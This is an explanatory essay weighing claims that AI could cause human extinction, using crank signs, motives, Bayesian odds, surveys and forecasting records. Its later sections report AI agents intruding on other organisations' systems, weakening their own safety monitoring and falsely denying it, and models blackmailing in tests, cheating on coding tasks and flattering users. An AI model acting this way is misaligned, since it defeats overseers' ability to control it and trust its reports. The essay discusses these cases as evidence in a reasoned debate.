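- A primarily oppositional group exists mainly to attack a theory, such as relativity.
- Revolutionary intent means wanting to change how science itself works, as creationists do when they make room for divine intervention.
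- A claim is past its sell-by date when scientists once argued about it but have moved on, as with parapsychology.
- Norm violation includes the "research" that tobacco and oil lobbies bought to manufacture doubt.
- Oblique orientation means addressing the public instead of other scientists, as astrologers do.

Collins and colleagues offer their criteria to help officials decide whom to listen to, and state that the criteria concern how people do science, not whether they are right. Even so, the first criterion has some bearing on whether they are right. The Natural Philosophy Alliance, a group of dissident physicists, recognises no authority except logic and data. Anyone who took that literally could never rely on another person's measurements and would have to do all of physics alone. In practice, its members agree on little except that the mainstream is wrong.

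Mainstream physicists filter papers partly by social standing. Most post their work on arXiv, an online archive that requires newcomers to get support from established contributors. Its founder, Paul Ginsparg, described the community as "our friends and the friends of our friends". An earlier version of the fieldwork paper, *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (2016), calls the archive's criteria "essentially social". Moderators also move about 30 of the 3,500 physics papers they receive each month to a "general physics" section, which insiders know to take less seriously. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013) objects that "hardly anybody" reads that section and that papers end up there because they seem unorthodox, for example by denying that the universe is expanding.

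A paper's appearance is an unreliable guide to whether its claims are right. Kelk and Devine (2012) compared 40 papers from arXiv and viXra, a rival archive that accepts almost anything. The viXra papers contained more numbered equations (559 against 481) but fewer than half as many references. All the arXiv authors belonged to a university or similar institution, compared with 35% of the viXra authors. A physicist quoted in *Automating the Horae* (2016) said that one diagram in an outsider's paper was the sort that makes physicists think "crackpot!", but that whether the ideas were right was "a separate question".

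### Error or low status?

| Sign | Connection with error | Connection with low status |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses correction | Strong, because known mistakes stay in the theory | Weak, since eminent people do it too |
| Contradicts well-tested results | Strong, because such results seldom fall | Weak |
| Makes no testable predictions | Moderate, because nothing can expose a mistake | Weak |
| Works in isolation | Moderate, because nobody catches mistakes | Strong, since newcomers have few contacts |
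| Invents jargon | Moderate, because undefined words hide gaps | Moderate, since an established author's new terms look normal |
| Complains of persecution | Moderate, if the complaint replaces an answer to criticism | Strong, since outsiders do get ignored |
| Claims to be a genius | Weak | Moderate, since others praise the eminent for them |
| Addresses the public | Weak | Strong, since outsiders can't get into journals |
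| Has no post, or formats papers oddly | Weak | Strong |

Refusing correction is also what working scientists complain about most. *Who are you calling a pseudoscientist?*, in Times Higher Education, recounts how scientists at social events answered when asked to describe a pseudoscientist. Most often they described a colleague rather than an astrologer. The colleague had published a crazy result and would not correct it, however often someone pointed out the mistake. Baez gives refusing correction only 5 points, compared with 40 for mentioning Galileo.

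Even a sign of low status can help an editor who has too much to read. Suppose 1,000 theories arrive from strangers and only two are sound. If 90% of the unsound ones and half of the sound ones show signs of a crank, an editor who discards everything with those signs will have about 101 left to read, including one of the two sound ones. That may be sensible for a journal, since the author of a rejected theory can try elsewhere. It is less sensible for someone screening warnings of disaster, because missing a true one could do far more harm.

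### When chatbots write the paper

Chatbots have made the outward signs of a crank easier to hide. Someone with a mistaken theory can now get correct spelling, neat equations and a long list of references in minutes. In *How LLMs lead crackpots astray*, contributors to a science forum describe what looks like a wave of physics cranks whose chatbots have encouraged them and made them impervious to criticism.

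References have become a weaker sign too. Mathijs de Vaan and colleagues found that papers written with the help of language models cited more varied sources, including more books, but the researchers could not tell whether the citations were appropriate (AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026)).

Critics question the motives of professionals too. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, the physicist and blogger Peter Woit discusses an AI-assisted paper by Stephen Hsu, a physicist who is now an AI entrepreneur. Woit thinks Hsu is motivated to promote the idea that AI can do theoretical physics.

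In 2025 the flood of false discoveries led members of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, to write guides for people who might have fooled themselves. One was for users who thought their chatbot had become conscious. Another, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, lists warning signs such as a long conversation with a chatbot that praises the idea, no previous publications in the field, and words like "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". A chatbot may even have told the user that their doubts prove the discovery is valid. The guide then recommends three steps:

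1. Open a fresh account with a different leading model and ask for a critical analysis, without saying whose work it is. Decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it.
2. Turn the idea into a precise hypothesis, publicly record what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, with the data, and politely ask experts for comments.

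The first step works because it removes the flattery, much as the electrician's sister did when she showed him that the chatbot would tell her the same thing. But the new model can make its own mistakes, especially about an idea that really is new.

A commenter objected to the second step because plenty of good science, such as building an instrument or finding a simpler explanation for known results, involves no hypothesis or experiment. The commenter would rather ask whether the person knows the current state of the field. The guide's author largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse.

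Many such submissions fit the description. *Is intelligence a process rather than an entity?*, a post that LessWrong's moderators rejected as written by a language model, proposes "fractal cognition" and intelligence that emerges from "recursion". But the guide also warns against dismissing an idea merely because a chatbot helped produce it, since ideas are valid or invalid "based on their content".

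### Proofs that don't depend on their author

Mathematicians can now have a computer check some of that content by writing a proof in Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. *We are in the era of Science Slop* summarises the appeal as "if it type-checks, it's correct". In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that certain quantum field theories, including the theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei, exist in a rigorous mathematical sense. The people overseeing the proof later released its Lean code, with a validation and an assessment.

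A program checks each step of this proof, and it would give the same result if an unknown amateur had submitted the file. There are reasons to doubt the source, since fundamental physics attracts cranks and OpenAI profits when its technology looks capable, but they don't affect that check. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one OpenAI announced, which is usually easier than checking the whole proof by hand.

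An AI catastrophe claim can't get a certificate like this. Someone could write in Lean that if companies build a superintelligence, it will have aims nobody intended, that any superintelligence with such aims will kill everyone, and that everyone will therefore die if companies build one. Lean would accept the argument, but it would have checked only that the conclusion follows from the premises, and hardly anyone disputes that. LeCun and Hubinger disagree about the premises, and a proof checker can't test how future machines will behave. Until there is better evidence, people are tempted to judge the speaker instead.

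### A retired engineer and a bestseller

Victor, a hypothetical retired radio engineer, has spent six years alone on a theory of AI doom. He thinks the world's data centres will fall into a "recursive resonance" in 2031 and that the resulting mind will kill everyone. A chatbot has told him the mathematics is sound. He has sent the theory to 40 researchers, and when one of them pointed out that data centres don't resonate, he replied that people had laughed at Galileo and that the AI companies were suppressing his work.

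On Baez's index, Victor gets 5 points for five false statements, 10 for the undefined term, 20 for mentioning his six years of work and that he worked alone, 40 for Galileo and 40 for the conspiracy. With the starting credit of −5, his total is 110. If he asks the chatbot to make his letter more modest and it removes everything except the false statements and the undefined term, his score drops to 10, though the theory is as bad as before.

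Now compare him with Yudkowsky and Soares, who make their case in a book for the general public.

| Sign | Victor | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Yes | Partly: Yudkowsky founded their institute and LessWrong, but both argue with outside researchers |
| Refuses correction | Yes, on a simple point of fact | Disputed |
| Contradicts well-tested results | Yes | No |
| Invented jargon | Yes, undefined | Yes, mostly explained |
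| Low opinion of other researchers | Yes | Often, in Yudkowsky's case |
| Addresses the public | No, he writes to experts | Yes |
| Lacks credentials | Has an engineering degree | Yudkowsky has no degree |

Victor's clearest faults are his false claim about data centres and his response when someone corrected it. These are good reasons to ignore his theory, but not to reject his conclusion, because a bad argument for a conclusion leaves it as likely as it was before. Other people share his conclusion without relying on resonance.

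Yudkowsky and Soares score several points for status alone, because Yudkowsky is self-taught and the pair published a popular book instead of a series of journal articles. But someone who wants governments to ban a technology has good reason to address voters, so a book is weak evidence that they are avoiding experts. Hinton, a Nobel laureate with a long record in the journals, would score close to zero on the same signs. He makes a weaker claim than theirs, that the risk is significant, but much of the reasoning is similar, so the difference in scores mainly reflects who is speaking.

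The entry on correction is the hardest to fill in. Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 to hasten superintelligence and later decided that it could be disastrous, a larger change of mind than most people make in public. He has also published long written debates with critics, including Christiano. His opponents can reply that his main conclusion has hardly moved since, even though today's language models differ considerably from the AI he was writing about then. To settle this, a reader would have to check whether he answered particular objections.

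Being able to answer every objection doesn't settle whether someone is a crank either. Gardner warned that a brilliant crank has anticipated every objection, and cited George Bernard Shaw's account of a flat-earth speaker who out-argued everyone in the hall. The usual signs can therefore miss a crank who debates well and has a respectable publisher, as well as wrongly flag someone who isn't a crank.

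### When a motive counts against a belief

Lists of crank signs mostly describe how people behave. Arguments from motive go further and explain why someone believes or says something. Such an explanation counts against the claim only if we are relying mainly on the person's word and the same cause would have led them to believe or say it even if it were false.

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is about to collapse. If he would give this warning for 90% of dangerous roofs and 10% of sound ones, it has a likelihood ratio of 9. Then she learns that he earns a commission on new roofs and would give the same warning for 60% of sound ones. The ratio falls to 1.5. If he gives the warning for every roof, the ratio is 1 and she can ignore it, but his commission still isn't evidence that the roof is sound.

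If he also shows her a rotten beam, his earnings have no bearing on whether it is rotten. She might still wonder whether he searched 40 beams to find one bad one. Motive can affect which evidence and arguments people present, so it is reasonable to look harder for what a motivated speaker has left out.

Hubinger's figure of 10% is partly testimony, because outsiders can't see everything that led him to it. His motives and associates are therefore relevant to how much weight the number deserves. Hamiel points out that Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, so the agreement between the two men is not fully independent. Yudkowsky and Soares's book consists mostly of arguments that anyone can examine, and those arguments are no weaker if the two writers enjoy the attention.

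### Science fiction, status and sales

Hamiel blames science fiction for much of the fear. A story needs something to go wrong, so people who learn about AI from films see a very unrepresentative sample of futures and mistake familiar scenes for likely ones. Films about killer robots would exist whether or not AI was dangerous, which is a good reason to distrust dread that comes from them. That argument has little bearing on a claim about how a particular model behaved in a test. Films can also falsely reassure people, since the humans usually win.

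Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, gives a more detailed account of how alarm grows. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his newsletter The Batch, he describes people who began with mild statements about AI, received praise and attention, and became more alarmist. Having taken a public position, they felt obliged to stay consistent with it. Praise and attention would have the same effect even if the danger were imaginary. Ng's account is probably the best of the arguments from motive, because it describes an ordinary process that requires no dishonesty.

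Readers can test Ng's account against a person's record. Applause is a less likely explanation if the person's estimate rose after new evidence appeared than if it rose as their audience grew. Ng doesn't name anyone or provide such a record. He also concedes that a particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and that arguments about substance matter most.

The marketing argument is that AI companies benefit from warning that AI is dangerous. Hamiel calls these warnings a "humble brag", because AI that could wipe out humanity must be powerful, and investors like powerful AI. If Altman says that OpenAI's models could cause extinction and Amodei stays silent, OpenAI's models seem better. Ng adds that frightened governments may put heavy rules on a company's smaller competitors. Ball thinks the industry has promoted a myth of brilliant men creating things that nobody else can understand,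 and that these men now seem to believe it. If so, their warnings could be both a sales pitch and sincere.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might destroy humanity, they should stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money. He says it is as if Ford published a glossy report on how its trucks might burst into flames and then kept selling them.

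A third possibility is that the companies believe in the danger and also believe that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. That may be a self-serving excuse, but people can sincerely believe such excuses. One of Newport's readers brought up the fossil fuel companies, which knew in the 1970s that their products were dangerous and hid it. Another replied that AI companies advertise the danger for the same reason the fossil fuel companies hid it, to attract investment.

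Both readers may be right about different admissions. A company might say "Our technology could become powerful enough to end the world" to impress investors, even if its products were harmless. "We have no plan for controlling what we are building" is a much worse advertisement. Hubinger said roughly that about Anthropic and superintelligence, and it deserves more weight than a grand statement about the power of AI. The marketing argument is also hard to apply to Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

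### Cults and paranoid personalities

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning tests, is among those who see cult dynamics in the fear of AI. The strongest version of the argument is that a group offers its members a secret about the end of the world and a part in preventing it, along with friends and sometimes a salary. Members who doubt the secret risk losing all of this, so they have reasons unrelated to AI to keep believing it.

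Such loyalty can survive repeated failure. Gardner describes Wilbur Voliva, a flat-earth preacher in Illinois who predicted that the world would end in 1923, then in 1927, 1930 and 1935. Several thousand followers remained even after his death.

This is a good reason to discount agreement inside a close community, and some people who worry about AI have wondered publicly whether it applies to them. It explains less about people who came to the worry from outside. Hinton spent most of his career building the technology, and changing his mind brought him into conflict with old colleagues such as LeCun. A cult's existence also doesn't show that its central belief is false, since a group could form the same way around a real danger.

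*Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns*, a post on LessWrong, attributes the fear of AI to personality. It argues that people who see AI as a hidden enemy waiting to betray humanity resemble people with paranoid personality disorder, and that others are obsessive, grandiose or unable to tolerate uncertainty. The strongest version of this argument is about who speaks up. If a small share of any population expects betrayal everywhere, those people will be the first to warn about a new technology, however safe it is, so their warnings would be weak evidence of danger.

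The post gives no data on the personalities of people who fear AI, and it undermines its argument by conceding that fear of nuclear war was rational. Anxious and suspicious people presumably feared nuclear war more than others did, but the missiles were real. The explanation also fits some believers badly. A researcher who fears that a flaw in training will lead a system to pursue the wrong goal is not attributing malice to it. A commenter added that the post doesn't distinguish human extinction from the collapse of societies, which has happened several times.

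### Reasons to play the risk down

These arguments apply to people who are unworried about AI as well as to those who are worried. Tobacco and oil lobbies paid for doubt about the dangers of their products, which Collins and colleagues count as a violation of scientific norms. An AI company that wants customers and light regulation has similar reasons to be reassuring. Newport wants AI companies to say, as a normal company would, that they don't intend to cause existential damage. But that assurance is very weak evidence of safety, because a normal company would give it whether its product was safe or it only hoped so.

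Individual critics have interests too. Ng strongly supports open-source AI, which safety laws could restrict, and he says so openly. LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta and then founded his own AI company. Marcus and Hamiel write for readers who enjoy scepticism about AI, so audience capture could affect them as easily as it affects people who predict catastrophe. Critics also have a motive unrelated to money or audience, since nobody wants to believe their children might die.

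LeCun may still be right, but his having "zero concerns" should reassure us less than his argument about leaky test environments, because others can check that argument.

Testimony is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interests. Hinton gave up a position at Google to warn about AI, which makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it doesn't make him a better forecaster. If the head of an AI safety charity announced that the danger was small, her sincerity would also be easier to believe, because her donors might well stop giving.

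## Weighing a claim that has no precedent

Whatever the speaker's motives, someone still has to weigh the claim itself. Critics often begin with Carl Sagan's famous rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

### How much evidence is enough

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, makes the slogan exact. In its odds form:

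odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose that one dam in 1,000 of a certain old design fails in any given year, and a resident says that the dam above her town will fail this year. Before anyone inspects it, the odds are 1 to 999. Then an engineer finds water seeping through the wall, which is 5 times as likely at a dam that is about to fail as at a sound one. A satellite company finds that the wall has moved, with a ratio of 4, and a diver finds cracks at the base, with a ratio of 3. If the findings are independent, the ratios multiply:

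1/999 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 60/999

This is a probability of 60/(60 + 999), or about 5.7%. The dam will probably hold, but the risk is high enough that few people would want to sleep below it.

Now suppose that the satellite company and the diver never looked at the dam, but read the engineer's report and repeated its conclusion. Their reports add no evidence, so the odds are 5/999 and the probability is about 0.5%. Anyone who treats their reports as independent evidence will overestimate the probability more than tenfold.

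Most real evidence falls between these extremes. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks may each have noticed different things, but they all worked at Anthropic and presumably saw many of the same models and heard the same arguments. Their three warnings are probably worth more than one independent warning but much less than three.

"Extraordinary evidence" means evidence with a high likelihood ratio, and it can look ordinary. If a newspaper prints 4,718,223 as the winning lottery number, readers believe it, although the odds against that number were ten million to one. The paper would almost never print that number unless it had won.

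The amount of evidence required also depends on how strong the claim is. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, a combined likelihood ratio of about 10 raises the probability to 1%, 111 raises it to 10%, and 999 raises it to 50%. A critic who demands proof that AI will kill everyone is therefore asking Hubinger for much more than his claim requires. He still needs a lot of evidence if those starting odds are right.

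### Which past cases to count

The starting odds for the dam came from the records of other dams. Nobody has records of superintelligences, so the starting odds for AI catastrophe depend on which set of past cases, or reference class, we compare it to.

No evidence can change a probability of exactly zero, because zero times any number is still zero. Some critics say that forecasts of human extinction should start at zero because that is its base rate, but such a forecast would stay at zero even while extinction was happening. A common alternative is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has failed to happen n times a probability of 1/(n + 2) the next time. If 998 predictions of the end of the world had all been wrong, the rule would give the next one a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

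Other reference classes lead to very different answers. The starting probabilities in this table are invented, and the evidence has a combined ratio of 60 in every row.

| Reference class | Starting probability | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the end of the world | 1 in 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Powerful new technologies | 1 in 200 | 23% |
| More capable groups displacing weaker ones | 1 in 5 | 94% |

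Two people could agree on every piece of evidence and still end up at 5.7% and 94%. Much of the disagreement about AI may come from this choice, which people seldom state.

None of the three classes fits well. Most people who predicted the end of the world relied on scripture, numerology or comets. Their failures show that such methods don't work, but are weak evidence about a prediction based on how machines behave in tests. The failures also show that people are drawn to stories about the end of the world, so any new one warrants some caution.

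One can define the class of new technologies as broadly or narrowly as one likes. If it includes the bicycle and the dishwasher, it has thousands of harmless members. Limiting it to technologies that could kill millions of people, such as nuclear weapons, leaves only a handful, too few to support a figure like 1 in 200.

People who fear AI often prefer a reference class of cases in which a more capable group met a weaker one. The Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe, and the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, died out within a few centuries of people's arrival. But many weaker peoples and species survived such encounters, and humans design and train AI, while the moa had no part in making the humans they met. Using this class also means assuming much of what is in dispute, that AI will become more capable than humanity and pursue aims of its own.

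A more careful approach is to give that assumption its own probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will become such a rival, a 20% chance of extinction if it does, and a 0.1% chance if it doesn't. The starting probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 2.1%. Evidence about whether AI is becoming a rival can change the 10%, and people who disagree can at least see which number they disagree about.

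### A prediction nobody could see come true

Survivorship also biases the record of failed doomsday predictions. Suppose somebody predicts the end of the world on each of 1,000 inhabited planets, and a third of the predictions come true. Historians on the surviving planets will still find that every such prediction on their own planet has failed. A perfect record of failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears to be, though philosophers disagree about how far survivors should correct for this.

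It also means that nobody can fairly dismiss people who warn of extinction for having no past successes, because no such successes could exist.

But this excuse applies only to predictions that would leave no witnesses. No new technology has killed a tenth of humanity, and if this happened often, survivors would have recorded it. A forecaster who was certain that the world would end by a particular date, and is still alive afterwards, was wrong. The absence of possible witnesses also doesn't support the prediction itself, since the same is true of Victor's theory that data centres will resonate in 2031.

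### The charge that the claim is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to test. The three critics founded Mechanize, and the company's opponents tell them its work will destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI system gives it preferences that nobody intended and differ greatly from human ones, and that a powerful enough system will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They also say that a friendly chatbot is poor evidence of friendly preferences, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same about anybody. If a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, she could be planning to poison everyone, but it is silly to think so without specific evidence of a plot. They add that Yudkowsky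 and Soares did not foresee that today's language models would be this capable and this easy to make friendly, yet claim that the outcome fits their theory.

This complaint is partly right, as Bayes' rule shows. If the theory of alien preferences makes friendly chatbots as likely as the rival theory does, then they have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't count against it. But they don't count for it either, so the theory needs support from somewhere else.

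Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some support for their theory, citing six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users into delusion. If finding such behaviour counts as evidence for their theory, finding none must count against it. Suppose their theory gives a 60% chance that testers will catch a model scheming in a given year, and the rival theory gives 30%. Catching one is then twice as likely under their theory as under the rival (0.6/0.3), while catching none is only about 0.57 times as likely (0.4/0.7). If they accept this, their theory is testable, though each test is weak.

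Barnett and colleagues answer that the six behaviours are rare and that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. The comparison is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a less convincing reason for reassurance. As a commenter on their essay pointed out, a superintelligent human could also be very dangerous, because people want different things and many are selfish.

Another commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour won't appear until systems are capable enough to hide their aims. This may be true, and it makes today's good behaviour less reassuring, but it is not evidence that future systems will have aims to hide.

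The essay also attacks the theory directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce but produced creatures that love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues say that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the method developers use to train AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues think training is closer to how a child learns, and a child who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will predictably condemn it too.

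Another main disagreement is over whether engineers will have more than one try. Yudkowsky and Soares think they won't, because the first system able to kill everyone must already be safe. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world either. Developers would use this period to find and fix problems, as they have with successive chatbots.

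The events of 2026 look something like the start of that middle period. Agents have broken into other companies' systems, and people have noticed and responded. But the argument depends on the period lasting long enough. It can also become unfalsifiable, because no incident could count against it if every incident is treated as another problem to fix. Barnett and colleagues could avoid this by stating how quickly each kind of incident should become rarer.

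### Hamiel's question

Hamiel advises readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen, and says the answer will be "nothing but vibes". He thinks "the AI will figure it out" describes magic, not technology. He also objects to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into them, arguing that somebody would notice the factory long before that.

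It is reasonable to ask how AI could cause a catastrophe, and some writers have tried to answer with scenarios. A third of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about an AI called Sable, and Barnett and colleagues criticise that part for being a story. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes the coming years in detail, and AI wipes out humanity in one of its two endings. Writers who describe a scenario seem to be writing science fiction, but they seem vague if they leave it out.

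Adding detail also makes a scenario less likely. If a story has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about a 3% chance of happening. The total risk is higher if many other routes lead to the same outcome, but somebody has to argue that those routes exist. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat her, as people who fear AI often point out. She is sure because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners, and there is no similar record of superintelligences competing with humanity.

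A scenario is useful for showing which steps to check. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) discusses one from *The New York Times* in which AI systems hack their way out of confinement and design a supervirus. Butterick, a lawyer who brought the first lawsuits over the data used to train generative AI, considers such scenarios an unhelpful product of science fiction, but he finds the escape plausible because systems have already done it. The virus would be harder, since making one requires materials, equipment and probably people.

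RAND's researchers examined several routes to extinction in this way, including nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that extinction would be hard to achieve. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, so an AI would have to kill the survivors by other means and then keep itself running without human help. Hamiel concludes that RAND found no evidence that AI could cause extinction, but the researchers themselves did not rule it out.

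The study is moderately good evidence against extinction, because a team looking for a reliable route to it would have been more likely to find one if an easy one existed. It is much weaker evidence against lesser catastrophes, such as a disease that kills 1% of people, which would still be 80 million deaths.

### Predictions that could fail sooner

People who worry about AI catastrophe also make predictions about the next few years, and some of these could turn out to be wrong.

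| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI | Its contribution levels off for several years |
| Progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to open-ended work | Agents keep failing at open-ended research while their test scores rise |
| More capable agents will still act against their makers' wishes | Such incidents become steadily rarer per million tasks |
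| Models behave better when they know that someone is testing them | They behave just as well when they can't tell |
| Developers' fixes will stop working on stronger models | Fixes for old models still work on new ones |

Each of these results should change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk of extinction, though none would prove it or rule it out. The invented researcher would lower her estimate from 10% to 3% if models behaved equally well when unobserved. This implies that she thinks the result is about 3.6 times as likely if AI won't cause extinction as if it will. A critic can ask her why the ratio isn't 2 or 20. If she had no answer and no result would change her estimate, it would be fair to call her claim unfalsifiable.

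At least one group has attached a date to such a prediction. In September 2026, 22 researchers, including Hinton, Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress could happen in months, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. According to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, they think that within two years AI could automate most complex AI research projects of the kind that now take people months. It should be fairly clear by the end of 2028 whether they were right.

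### What AI researchers think

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers. One version of its question on existential risk asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered that version gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

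The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Half of the researchers said 5% or less. The question also covers disempowerment, which people could survive, so anyone who answered 5% must, to be consistent, put extinction alone at 5% or lower. Still, at least half of the researchers said 5% or more. On those numbers, believing in a 5% risk is ordinary in the field, whereas near-certainty of extinction is unusual.

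The results depend heavily on who answers. In the same study, people attending an event about AI risk at Harvard answered a similar question before the event began, and their mean was 50.5%. The study attributes the gap largely to the kind of people who attend such events, along with changes in wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

The same caution applies to figures individuals volunteer. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several from September 2026. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* adds Neel Nanda of DeepMind,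 who said at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high". These people have relevant expertise, but the list can't show what a typical researcher thinks, because journalists quote alarming numbers more readily than dull ones.

In a newer survey about policy, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Someone could hold that view because they put the risk of extinction at 50%, because they put it at 1%, or because they worry about jobs. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a real risk that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the American government to help develop ways to slow development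 if necessary. The statement gives no probability and does not mention extinction.

Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds them divided over whether AI can keep improving itself, when that might start and how dangerous it would be. Many reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 0.4%, several times lower than AI experts' estimate.

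### Agents that misbehaved

Surveys measure opinions, but since the summer of 2026 there has also been more evidence of how AI agents behave. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all intruded on other organisations' systems. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

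Two later cases may be more worrying. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be a "benign" excess of persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These cases show that AI systems sometimes do things their makers don't want. They are weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because careless engineering could also produce most of them. LeCun blames leaky test environments, which would explain how an agent got out but not why one would make a false denial, although models also say false things by mistake.

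The number 19 is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out or how thoroughly OpenAI searched. If the agents carried out billions of tasks, serious misbehaviour is very rare. But a rare failure can matter a lot if a system is capable enough. It would be more informative to know whether the rate is rising or falling as models improve.

### The pace at Anthropic

Hubinger's fear depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The idea is decades old, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) observes that people in the field now treat it as a real possibility. Hamiel wrote in September that there was no evidence for it.

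Some evidence was published on 5 November, after METR, an organisation that independently tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that growth in computing power does not explain it.

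The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main measurement is a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

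A doubled pace of progress may or may not lead to an explosion. Suppose an improvement that used to take a year now takes six months. If each later improvement of the same size takes half as long as the one before, the times are 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them will take less than 12 months in total. If each takes 10% longer than the last, because the easy ideas run out, progress slows down again. METR measured Anthropic's current pace, which doesn't settle which of these will happen. Lorica reports that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

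In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This fits Hubinger's statement that present models are fairly safe but that he fears what they may help to build.

### Who forecast AI progress best

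Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most groups had underestimated progress. This contradicts a common criticism of these warnings, that AI people always exaggerate. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd also scored his own forecasts, which were better than most but underestimated progress too.

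| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
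| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026 |

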